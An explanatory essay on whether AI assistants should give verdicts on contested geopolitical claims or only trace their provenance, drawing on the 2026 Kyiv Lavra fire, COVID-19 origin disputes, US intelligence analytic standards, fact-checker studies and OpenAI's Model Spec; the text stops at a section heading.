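# Should AI assistants judge contested geopolitical claims or only show where they come from?

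## What are the two ways to answer "is this disinformation?"

People now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to check the news. Some of the claims they check are contested, meaning that governments, media or experts dispute them at the time the user asks, such as claims about who shelled a hospital or whether an election count was honest. An assistant can respond in two broad ways. In a *verdict design*, it states whether the claim is true, false, disinformation or undecided, with or without a level of confidence. In a *provenance-only design*, it shows the evidence for and against the claim along with its provenance, which is the record of where a claim, image or document came from and how it spread, and the user draws the conclusion.

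Both designs produce answers in the same way. An assistant with web search turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches some of the resulting pages, and gives their text to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer with citations that link to the pages. Google gave NPR a similar account of its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, saying the system may run several related searches in the background and combine what it finds. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose paper NPR cites, found that the cited pages failed to support about one in nine of the factual claims in the Overviews, though only a small fraction of those claims were made up. An answer that only reports where a claim came from is also written by a model, so it can be wrong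 about the origin.

### The fire at the Kyiv monastery

On the night of 14–15 June 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones and missiles, and the Dormition Cathedral of the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra caught fire. The Lavra, a World Heritage site, is an Orthodox monastery that dates from 1051, according to *Russia strikes leave historic Kyiv cathedral in flames* (Vaid, 2026). UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, cited reports of significant damage inside and out (UN News, 2026).

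Russia's Defence Ministry denied hitting the Kyiv monastery. Papachristou (2026), in *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery*, reported for Reuters that the ministry said a missile from a US-made Patriot air defence system had fallen on it, perhaps because Western countries had supplied Ukraine with expired stock. Ukraine's Security Service replied in *SSU shows wreckage of ‘Geran’ drone used by russia* that its officers had found pieces of fuselage and engine from a Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, at the point of impact. It said the pieces had markings from the Alabuga industrial zone in Russia and put the time of the hit at 01:50.

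StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, collected several rivals to the Patriot story from Russian outlets. In one, President Zelensky had destroyed the church deliberately "on British instructions". In another, somebody had planted the drone fragments on the roof in advance. The differences between these claims matter when answering questions about them. In a test of chatbots, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. A person could reject that premise and still think that a Ukrainian missile had misfired. Every chatbot rejected the premise, and Gemini's reply attributed the claim to "a Russian disinformation campaign aimed at deflecting blame".

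That phrase contains three assertions: the claim is false, it came from Russia, and the people behind it spread it for a purpose.

### What the word "disinformation" asserts

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading information that somebody spreads in order to deceive. The European Commission uses the terms slightly differently. It limits "misinformation" to content that people share without harmful intent, so the two categories don't overlap, and it defines disinformation as content that people spread "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain". Because this includes economic gain, someone who runs false war stories for the advertising money, without caring whether they are true, meets the Commission's definition of disinformation but may not meet the narrower one.

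Propaganda is an older and broader idea than disinformation. A University of Illinois page of scholarly definitions quotes a standard one by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell: "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" towards the response the propagandist wants. This definition doesn't require falsehood, and the philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *Propaganda Defined* that a propagandistic claim doesn't have to be false or insincere. In *Propaganda*, Quaranto and Stanley describe a long tradition that faults propaganda for persuading people in ways that bypass reason, often while looking like argument. They add that propaganda may aim only to create doubt, and give the example of the Russian state broadcaster RT, whose motto is "Question More". Several incompatible stories about one fire could create doubt even if nobody believed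 any of them.

The European Union has since adopted the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), which is defined without reference to falsehood. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), proposed the term in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) as a more accurate name for what foreign actors do. The threat report of the EEAS (2026), in nearly the same wording as in 2021, defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour has to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project on Russian disinformation, explains that disinformation is about content, while FIMI is about the actor and the actor's behaviour. A campaign that uses true facts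 can therefore still count as FIMI.

One reason to prefer behaviour is that intent is hard to establish. Bentzen (2024) makes this point in *Online information manipulation and information integrity*, a briefing for the European Parliament, and recalls that people at first dismissed the Watergate scandal as a politically motivated conspiracy theory. But the FIMI definition still contains the word "intentional", and the EEAS concedes in its 2021 paper that proving intent is one of the key challenges. It infers intent from a pattern, such as an actor's repeated use of the same combination of fake accounts, forged letters and cloned websites. An assistant assessing a single claim at one point in time seldom has evidence of such a pattern.

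A user who asks "is this disinformation?" is asking whether the claim is false, who started it and who passed it on, and whether those people meant to deceive. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether the claim is false depends on what hit the roof. The evidence strongly suggests a drone, since investigators found drone parts and the Russian account includes no comparable evidence. But the wreckage comes from the security service of a country at war with the accused. Independent images of debris are also scarcer than they might be, because Ukraine's Air Force has urged people not to post any; Russians use such pictures to argue that Ukrainians are attacking themselves, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims drones were being made at Dovzhenko Film Studios* (2026).

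Tracing the claim's origin means checking posts and timestamps. The Defence Ministry's statement is easy to document. In *SBU shows wreckage of Russian drone that attacked Kyiv Pechersk Lavra*, Bereziuk also counted several dozen anonymous Telegram channels and some named propagandists carrying the story, including a former Ukrainian member of parliament. The published accounts don't make clear whether the channels took the story from the ministry or the ministry took it from them. Professional investigators have the same problem on a larger scale. The EEAS detected 540 FIMI incidents in 2025 and attributed 35% of them to Russia or China, but warned that both states work through covert networks that complicate attribution.

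Intent is the hardest part to establish because it depends on what people knew. StopFake argues that Russian officials had no access to the site and so could not have known which weapon struck it. That is good evidence that the ministry asserted something it had not established, but it doesn't show that the ministry knew the statement was false (though a military may well have records of where it sent its own drones). The evidence of intent is stronger for a set of pictures that pro-Russian accounts spread as proof that photographers had been waiting on nearby roofs, because someone had to generate a scene that never took place. Yet a person who reposted those pictures may have believed them, which would make the repost an honest mistake rather than disinformation.

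Elizaveta Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023) met this problem when they audited two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Bing Chat, for *In Generative AI We Trust*. They took 25 statements on five topics, including Russia's war on Ukraine, and put each one in three languages and five versions, one without a source and four with attributions such as "Russian officials" or "US social media users". That made 375 prompts. The chatbots had to label each statement as true, false or borderline, and also as misinformation or disinformation, with definitions supplied. The researchers could check the labels for truth against correct answers, but they had none for misinformation or disinformation, because nobody can tell intent from a statement that does not mention it.

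A little arithmetic shows what the stronger word costs. If disinformation means "false and intended to deceive", then

P(disinformation) = P(false) × P(intent to deceive, given that it is false).

Suppose an assistant has grounds for 97% confidence that the Patriot story is false, and for 80% confidence that, if it is false, the ministry meant to deceive. (Both figures are invented.) The assistant can then call the story "false" with 97% confidence, but "disinformation" with only about 78%. Moving from "false" to "disinformation" without evidence about intent overstates the case. Answering "no" can also mislead, because a user who hears "no, this isn't disinformation" will probably assume the claim is true, when the people spreading it may instead be sincerely wrong.

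### From a list of links to a flat verdict

Each of the two designs covers part of a scale that runs from a bare list of links to a one-word ruling, with several steps in between. The probability in the table is again invented.

| What the assistant shows | For the Patriot claim | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | A list of pages about the fire | Everything, starting with which pages to open |
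| A traced origin | Telegram channels on the night, then Russia's Defence Ministry | Whether those sources are reliable, and what happened |
| An origin with an assessment of the sources | The same, plus a note that the ministry had no access to the site | What happened |
| Evidence for and against | The ministry's statement on one side, drone wreckage on the other | How much each item weighs |
| A graded probability | "About 3% likely to be true" | Whether 3% is low enough to dismiss the claim |
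| A flat verdict | "False" | Whether to trust the assistant |

The provenance-only design is complete in the fourth row, and the verdict design begins in the fifth. The boundary is not that firm, because an assessment of the sources already leans towards a conclusion. In the NPR test, researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts" and not from audited data. Strictly, this reply assesses only the sources, but few readers would believe the number after reading it.

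"Undecided" belongs to the verdict design, because it means someone has weighed the evidence and found that it does not settle the matter. A provenance-only answer makes no such finding, but readers may mistake one for the other. Institutions can be misread in the same way. UNESCO condemned "the reported strike" on the monastery and named no attacker. *"Absurd": Ukraine's Foreign Ministry responds to UNESCO statement on Russia's strike* (Pushko, 2026) reports that the ministry called the statement "absurd" and that its spokesperson asked why it was so hard to say "Russian strike". ICOMOS, the international council of heritage professionals that advises UNESCO, also condemned the strike and named the Russian Federation. UNESCO had not said that the attacker was unknown, but the ministry treated its silence as a position.

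### A claim's history and a file's history

"Provenance" also has a technical meaning, the history of a file. Camera makers and software companies can attach a cryptographically signed record to a photo or video that documents which device or program made it and how it was later edited. A related technique hides a watermark in the image itself. Here, tracing a claim's provenance means finding out who asserted it, when, and on what grounds. The claim may involve no file at all, as with the Defence Ministry's statement about the Patriot missile, which was a few lines of text.

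The monastery fire illustrates the gap between the two. In *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged*, Paternoster and Thomas (2026) ran two of the rooftop-photographer pictures through OpenAI's image verification tool, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark on the output of OpenAI's image generators. The pictures also showed the cathedral with a green roof, while verified photographs show a brown one. These findings discredit the pictures offered as evidence of staging, but they don't disprove the staging claim, since people can make fake pictures to support a true story too.

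A third picture showed the cathedral burning at night. A spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine shared it during the attack, and Ukrainian media republished it widely. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* found that it too appeared to carry the watermark. The spokesperson could not remember who had sent it, and the newspaper could not trace it further. The image was probably synthetic or edited, but the fire was real. Meta's platforms first restricted posts with the picture, then put "false information" labels on posts about the attack that contained authentic photographs and accurate facts. Meta blamed a technical error and removed the labels. Whatever the error was, a judgment about one image had been applied to claims whose truth did not depend on it.

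### The same claim, answered both ways

Suppose a user asks whether it is disinformation to say that Ukraine, not Russia, damaged the monastery. The two answers below illustrate how each design might respond. They are not the output of any assistant.

*Illustration: a verdict answer.*

> Yes, this is very probably disinformation. The claim is false. A Russian Geran-2 drone hit the Dormition Cathedral at about 01:50 on 15 June 2026, during a mass attack on Kyiv. Investigators recovered parts of its engine and fuselage from the site. This wreckage does not fit the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that a stray Patriot missile was to blame. Pro-Russian accounts also spread AI-made pictures to suggest that Ukraine had staged the attack, which points to an intent to deceive.

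*Illustration: a provenance-only answer.*

> Telegram channels blamed a Ukrainian air defence missile soon after the attack, and Russia's Defence Ministry officially made the same claim on 15 June. The ministry cited "confirmed reports" that a Patriot missile hit the monastery, and suggested that the missile had expired. Against this claim, Ukraine's Security Service, which belongs to a party to the war, published photographs of drone fragments from the cathedral with markings from a Russian industrial zone. A Ukrainian journalist also saw a second drone dive towards the monastery a few hours later and hit a building opposite, and ICOMOS attributed that night's attacks to Russia.

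The second answer contains no ruling, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on choices about what to include. It includes ICOMOS and leaves out UNESCO. If it did the reverse, the last line would suggest an open question rather than a settled one. It also omits the AI-made pictures because they support a different story (staging) from the one about the Patriot. That is defensible, but the pictures are the best evidence of a deception campaign, and a user who wants to know whether somebody is running one won't see them.

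The answer's wording also involves judgments. It warns that the Security Service "belongs to a party to the war" but doesn't say the same of the Russian ministry, perhaps because everyone knows it. Calling the fragments "from the cathedral" accepts the Ukrainian account of where they lay, which the planted-evidence story denies. The order of the arguments also reflects a judgment, and any choice of length implies a view of how strong each side's case is. The case for the claim gets one sentence and the case against it gets three, which readers will notice. Giving them equal space would be worse, because it would create false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

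How far back to trace a claim is also a judgement. In the illustration, StopFake cites the journalist Serhii Okunev as having witnessed the strike on the Lavra firsthand. But in *The Russian strike on the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra*, Okunev (2026) describes learning of the hit on the cathedral from social media and news channels, setting out for the monastery, and being close by when another drone clipped a tower and exploded against the Mystetskyi Arsenal, a historic building across the road. That was after four in the morning, more than two hours after the Security Service says the cathedral was hit. The testimony is still valuable, because it places a Russian drone in a dive over the monastery that night. Okunev also saw small pieces of Shahed wreckage near the cathedral and spoke to monks and residents who all described a drone. But this isn't eyewitness evidence of the disputed hit, so an assistant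 that stopped at the fact-check would have overstated what Okunev saw.

The verdict answer rests on all of these choices as well, only out of sight, and adds one more at the end.

### The first-pass case for each

The simplest argument for giving a verdict is that it answers the user's question. A page of sources leaves users to work out the answer themselves, which they may not be able to do. To weigh the evidence on the monastery, they need to know that a Geran-2 is a Russian weapon, that Alabuga is a place in Russia, and that debris from a drone looks different from debris from a Patriot missile. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only debunk was in Turkish. A chatbot found it and reported what it contained. A bare link to the Turkish page would not have helped most English-speaking users. And when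 the evidence is as one-sided as it is here, an answer without a conclusion can leave people thinking that the matter is open.

Showing provenance instead leaves the judgement with the user, which has practical advantages apart from any principle about who should decide. In the first hours after the attack, before the Security Service released its photographs, an assistant would have had little beyond the statements of two governments at war. An accurate report of who was claiming what would still have been accurate a week later. A verdict then might have turned out right, but it would have rested mostly on which government had the better record. Provenance also lets the user weigh each piece of evidence separately, so someone who distrusts the Ukrainian security service can discount the wreckage and see what is left. A verdict already combines it with the other evidence. On intent, an assistant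 can show who said what and when without claiming to know what anyone was thinking.

Google defended its products along these lines when NPR marked some of their answers as failures. A spokesperson said many of the answers gave "useful context and links for people to learn more for themselves". That defence depends on the context being right. In the same test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. It replied that the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, but a user judging the claim from that answer would have started with the wrong source.

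## How do human analysts and fact-checkers handle the choice?

Long before AI assistants did, intelligence analysts and fact-checkers had to decide how much to judge claims and how much to show where they come from. US intelligence analysts follow written rules that require them to give both a judgment and the sources behind it.

### What US analysts must state

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the CIA and every other US intelligence agency, sets rules for all their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must keep the information they have collected separate from their own assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations and, in a new report,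 explain any change from the previous one.

To express likelihood, analysts must pick from a fixed list of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
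| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

No band on this scale reaches 0% or 100%. The previous section's invented probabilities for the Patriot story translate to "almost certainly false" (97%) but only "probably disinformation" (78%).

Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the basis for the judgement: how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the reasoning holds up. Suppose two analysts each put an event at 60%, one after reading forty independent but conflicting reports and the other from a single report and a hunch. The second analyst's estimate is much more likely to change when another report arrives. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

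Readers still confuse confidence with likelihood. A National Intelligence University paper, released in 2024, five years after its information cut-off, found that agencies disagreed on what a confidence level meant. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. According to the paper, confidence and likelihood may not be fully separable, because the same factors support both. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then states low confidence. This is nonsensical because evidence that weak should have lowered the probability. An AI assistant that labelled its answers "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence without defining those terms would have the same problem.

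Under Directive 203, analysts must not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". This counts against the provenance-only design, because by that standard an assistant that only lists the evidence about the monastery has left its work unfinished. But the directive applies to analysts whose readers are officials who have to act on the answer, and each agency has a programme for reviewing its analysts' work. A chatbot that answers millions of strangers has neither that readership nor that review, so the clause is a reason to want verdicts from assistants only if somebody checks how good those verdicts are.

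### Grading the source apart from the information

A companion rule, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers provenance. Analysts must add an endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source, and should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. (An assistant following that rule would have cited the journalist Serhii Okunev's own account of the night in Kyiv instead of StopFake.) Each source also needs a descriptor, a short note on what affects its quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its age and the possibility of deception. The directive strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that explains which matter most and where they conflict. It warns against exhaustive lists. Analysts who cite something that may change or disappear, such as an internet post, must keep a record of it for at least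 a year.

Many military and police analysts use a more compact system, the Admiralty code, which has a letter for the source and a number for the information. The grades, as set out in *Admiralty Scale*, a version that software can read and attach to reports, are these:

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
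| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, traces the code to NATO doctrine and says sources and reports are graded separately to keep the assessment unbiased. A habitual liar sometimes tells the truth, so an E source can supply a report that deserves a 1. F and 6 mean "cannot be judged", not "worst". A new, anonymous Telegram channel gets an F because nobody knows its record. The code doesn't help if the analyst misidentifies the source. An analyst who accepted Meta AI's attribution of a fake video to *Le Point* would have given the video the magazine's grade.

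Put together, these rules produce an answer that belongs to neither of the two designs. For the monastery, it might look like this.

*Illustration: an answer in the analysts' format.*

> A Russian drone almost certainly hit the cathedral, and the Russian Defence Ministry's claim about a Patriot missile is almost certainly false. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because the main physical evidence is wreckage collected by Ukraine's Security Service, which belongs to a party to the war. A journalist who reached the area later that night saw a second drone dive towards the monastery. The Russian ministry, also a party to the war, had no access to the site and has shown no missile fragments. An independent examination of the debris could change this assessment.

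The user gets a conclusion and enough information to discount it. The agencies seldom give the public both, because Directive 206 requires them to remove the sourcing before they publish a product, to protect how they obtained the information. The public sees only a judgment and a confidence level, and cannot check either.

### Ratings, and findings without ratings

Fact-checkers can print their sources, so they disagree instead about whether and how to give a verdict. PolitiFact, a US outlet, rates claims on a six-step scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which it reserves for false claims that are also ridiculous. A reporter proposes the rating and three editors vote on it. *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column gave claims one to four "Pinocchios". FactCheck.org, at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes its findings without a rating.

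A fact-check without a rating can still judge a claim rather than only show where it comes from. FactCheck.org articles usually say in their opening lines that a claim is wrong or lacks evidence. Without a rating, they don't have to sum up in one word a claim that is right about one thing and misleading about another. However, a hurried reader can't take in the result at a glance, and a platform can't easily use it to label posts.

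PolitiFact and Snopes usually agree when they rate the same claim. For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Sian Lee, Aiping Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles from the two sites and found 749 claims that both had checked. The ratings matched for 521 of them, or 70%. Most of the other 228 differed only slightly, and after the researchers adjusted for these minor differences, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

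Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) is less reassuring. It compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less in the middle of the scale, around "Half True" and "Mostly False". I think the two results are compatible, because rumours that both Snopes and PolitiFact check are often crude hoaxes, whereas politicians tend to say things that are partly right.

 

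Fact-checkers disagree more on broad disputes. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), by Morgan Marietta, David Barker and Todd Bowser, compared how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post* handled climate change, the influence of racism and the consequences of the national debt. The outlets differed substantially in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. None of these studies concentrated on wars or foreign governments, but contested geopolitical claims often also combine a true element, a loaded word and a dispute about causes. Any test that scores an AI bot against one outlet's ratings also depends on where that outlet draws the line between ratings.

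### Are the claims too ambiguous to rate?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue that fact-checkers have a deeper problem than inconsistent scales, because they treat political facts as unambiguous when many are open to interpretation. They object to giving one rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions before the outcome is known. Claims about causes are hard to rate for similar reasons. Whether "Sanctions have crippled Russia's economy" is true depends on what counts as crippled and on how the economy would have done without sanctions, which nobody can observe. A checker who calls such a statement false makes a real political disagreement look like a lie.

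In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Michelle Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes and had grouped dedicated fact-checkers with news organisations that check facts only occasionally. Amazeen also presented a study that found fact-checkers highly consistent with one another, and argued that their work is important as long as politicians keep deceiving people in unambiguous ways.

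Uscinski replied the same year that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers who share a political outlook could all agree and be wrong. This is correct. For example, the US agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had broad backing among them and was badly wrong. But this doesn't make the wider objection sound, because many checked claims are about whether a particular thing happened. The question of what hit the cathedral roof has an answer even if the two governments never agree on it. The objection is strongest against single ratings for compound claims, and an assistant can meet much of it by splitting a claim into parts and judging only those that the evidence can settle.

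### The origin of COVID-19

The argument over where COVID-19 came from shows what can happen when an institution skips that step. At least four claims circulated: that the virus passed to people from animals, that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, that an engineered virus escaped, and that China built it as a weapon. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. By its wording, the rule still allowed people to say that a natural virus had escaped, but many took it as a ban on the whole laboratory theory.

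Facebook's policy of removing the claim that the Covid-19 virus was man-made lasted less than four months. PolitiFact had rated a virologist's claim to that effect "Pants on Fire" in September 2020, but it withdrew the fact-check in May 2021 because the position of the experts it had relied on had become more widely disputed. On 26 May, President Biden asked the intelligence agencies to report again on the virus's origin within 90 days. At that point, two agencies leaned towards an animal origin and one towards a laboratory accident, while most said they lacked the information to decide, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. Facebook stopped removing the claim on the day of Biden's request, citing the continuing investigations.

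The reversal didn't mean that the virus was man-made. In ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, published that August, the agencies judged that nobody had developed it as a biological weapon. Most also assessed "with low confidence" that it "probably was not genetically engineered", and two thought the evidence insufficient either way. Directive 203 forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, as this assessment does. Facebook had been deleting posts that said the virus was man-made, but if "probably" had its official meaning of 55–80%, the majority were leaving a 20–45% chance that somebody had engineered it.

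The agencies split on the main question. Four of them and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *One US intel agency assesses with ‘moderate confidence’ COVID emerged from Wuhan*. One agency, which later turned out to be the FBI, favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the rest were undecided. The agencies were reading much of the same intelligence and may not have meant the same thing by their confidence levels, so neither counting the split as five to one nor giving the single "moderate" more weight than the "lows" works well.

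The Energy Department shifted to favouring a laboratory origin in 2023, with low confidence. The CIA did the same in January 2025, also with low confidence, and added that a natural origin remained plausible too. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA's change came from new analysis of existing intelligence, not new evidence. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reports that the agency had said for years that it couldn't reach a conclusion, until its outgoing director, William Burns, asked for a clear determination. The change therefore partly reflected his request. The *Daily Mail* then announced that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", leaving out the doubts the agency had clearly stated. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, rated the headline as misrepresenting its source.

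Both sides have since published more flat verdicts. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard released documents as she left office as director of national intelligence, under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI). The release accused Anthony Fauci, former head of the US infectious diseases institute, of suppressing the truth. An article in Zeteo (2026) argues that the evidence points to live animals at Wuhan's Huanan market and "is not consistent with a lab leak".

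DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, went through the 391-page release document by document. The release contains no intelligence assessment that research Fauci funded had started the pandemic, and it identifies no US-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. It does show analysts consulting experts on both sides and rejecting Fauci as an outside reviewer because of the apparent conflict of interest. DiResta thinks that a laboratory incident and a natural spillover are both plausible, and that China's obstruction has made the truth harder to establish. A WHO advisory group had reached a similar position in 2025. It leaned towards an animal origin but could not exclude a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. The argument over the remaining secret records continues. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy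 over COVID origins records*, reports a retired officer's view that the intelligence reports stayed readable after redaction, contrary to ODNI's case for withholding more of them.

Gabbard's release is a hard case for provenance-only answers. An assistant that traced the claim to the director of national intelligence would have been accurate, but it would also have lent the claim the authority of her office. The Admiralty code is useful here because it grades the source and the claim separately, and a normally reliable source can release a claim that its own documents don't support.

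### What a provenance-only answer would have said in early 2021

If a user had asked in mid-February 2021, a week after Facebook's announcement, whether calling the virus man-made was disinformation, the public record would have supported an answer like this.

*Illustration: a provenance-only answer, February 2021.*

> Claims that the virus was made in a laboratory have circulated since early 2020. In April 2020 US intelligence agencies said they agreed with the scientific consensus that it was not man-made or genetically modified, but were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Last month the US State Department said several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell ill in autumn 2019, with symptoms that fit either COVID-19 or common seasonal illnesses, but it did not publish its evidence. On 9 February the leader of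 a WHO mission to Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The mission depended on data from Chinese authorities, and one member, Peter Daszak, runs an organisation that funded research at the Wuhan institute. The WHO's director-general has since said that all hypotheses remain open, and nobody has identified the animal source.

This answer would not have needed to be withdrawn, even in part, in May. Readers also learn from it that an engineered virus is different from a laboratory accident, a distinction Facebook's wording blurred, and that Daszak had an interest in the outcome. It would have served readers better than a deleted post, which taught them nothing about the evidence and gave some a reason to suspect a cover-up.

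The answer would still have had gaps. An assistant can only trace what is public, and a May 2020 assessment from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stayed secret until Gabbard's release. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that the assessment concluded the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus existed at the Wuhan institute. That doesn't show that a release took place. The answer also gives little help to someone who has heard that China built the virus as a weapon. The case against that claim was already much stronger than the case against an accident, but a reader could finish the paragraph thinking the two were equally open.

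An answer in the style of Directive 203 could have judged the parts of the weapon claim separately, rating a biological weapon very unlikely and an engineered virus unlikely, and leaving the choice between an animal source and a laboratory accident unresolved. It would have stated low confidence in all of these judgments and shown its sources. These ratings are a reconstruction, made easier by hindsight. But the April 2020 intelligence statement had already distinguished engineering from an accident, so anyone answering the question at the time could have done the same.

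## What rules do AI companies set for contested claims?

AI developers write the rules for their own assistants, whereas US intelligence analysts work under directives that their agencies can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long description of how their models should behave and use it in training. xAI publishes the system prompts for its assistant Grok, which are instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation and can quickly rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models don't yet fully behave as described, so these texts are better evidence of how a company wants its assistant to behave than of how it actually behaves.

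### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them matter most for contested claims. The first is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. The second is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

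Objectivity remains a strong default. The Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) adds that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like. If ChatGPT remembers that a user sympathises with Russia, it should still describe the fire at the Kyiv monastery as it would to a Ukrainian.

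In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one change by change and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The older wording is therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's thinking, although it is no longer in force.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules separates questions of fact from questions of value (OpenAI, 2025). For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context and take no stance, but it should call fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, wrong. "What hit the cathedral?" is a question of fact even though two governments disagree about the answer, so the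 first rule applies.

The same version's rule for topics with several perspectives fits contested claims less well. The assistant should describe the significant views and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", but acceptance and evidence can conflict. The Patriot story has the backing of a large government and much of that country's media, but almost no physical evidence. An assistant that went by acceptance would give the story considerable space, and the amount would depend on whose acceptance it counted. OpenAI limited the problem by favouring views that reliable sources support, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable, and the two sides in a war often disagree about that too.

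One of OpenAI's worked examples shows how it would resolve such a conflict. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes "protests and massacre" in 1989, then explains that many people in China haven't heard of them because China censors discussion of the events. The assistant judges what happened and adds some provenance, without giving equal space to the Chinese government's account. OpenAI marked two other answers as violations: a refusal, and a bland description of the square as a site of national celebrations.

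The example illustrated the principle that no topic is off limits. OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarising event "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the status quo. But this principle was only a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority, which the context of a conversation could implicitly override. The rule on objectivity was one level higher, so only an explicit instruction could override it.

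OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. The assistant could explain that no factual evidence supported a theory, but shouldn't offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. For the Patriot claim, this suggests an answer like "the evidence points to a Russian drone, and the ministry has shown no missile fragments". The guidance gives less support to leading with "Russian disinformation", which condemns the speaker as well as correcting the claim. The distinction between facts and values doesn't settle how an assistant should treat intent, which is a fact but one it can seldom establish.

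Two further rules concern how users phrase their questions. Under the 2025 rule against sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement for its own sake, the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the wording of the question. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Did Russia hit the monastery?" should get the same account of the drone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. An assistant needs to correct a false premise, but if the premise is only unsupported, it need only say that nobody has shown it to be true, which is often all it can say in the first hours after an attack.

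### When is a wrong answer worse than none?

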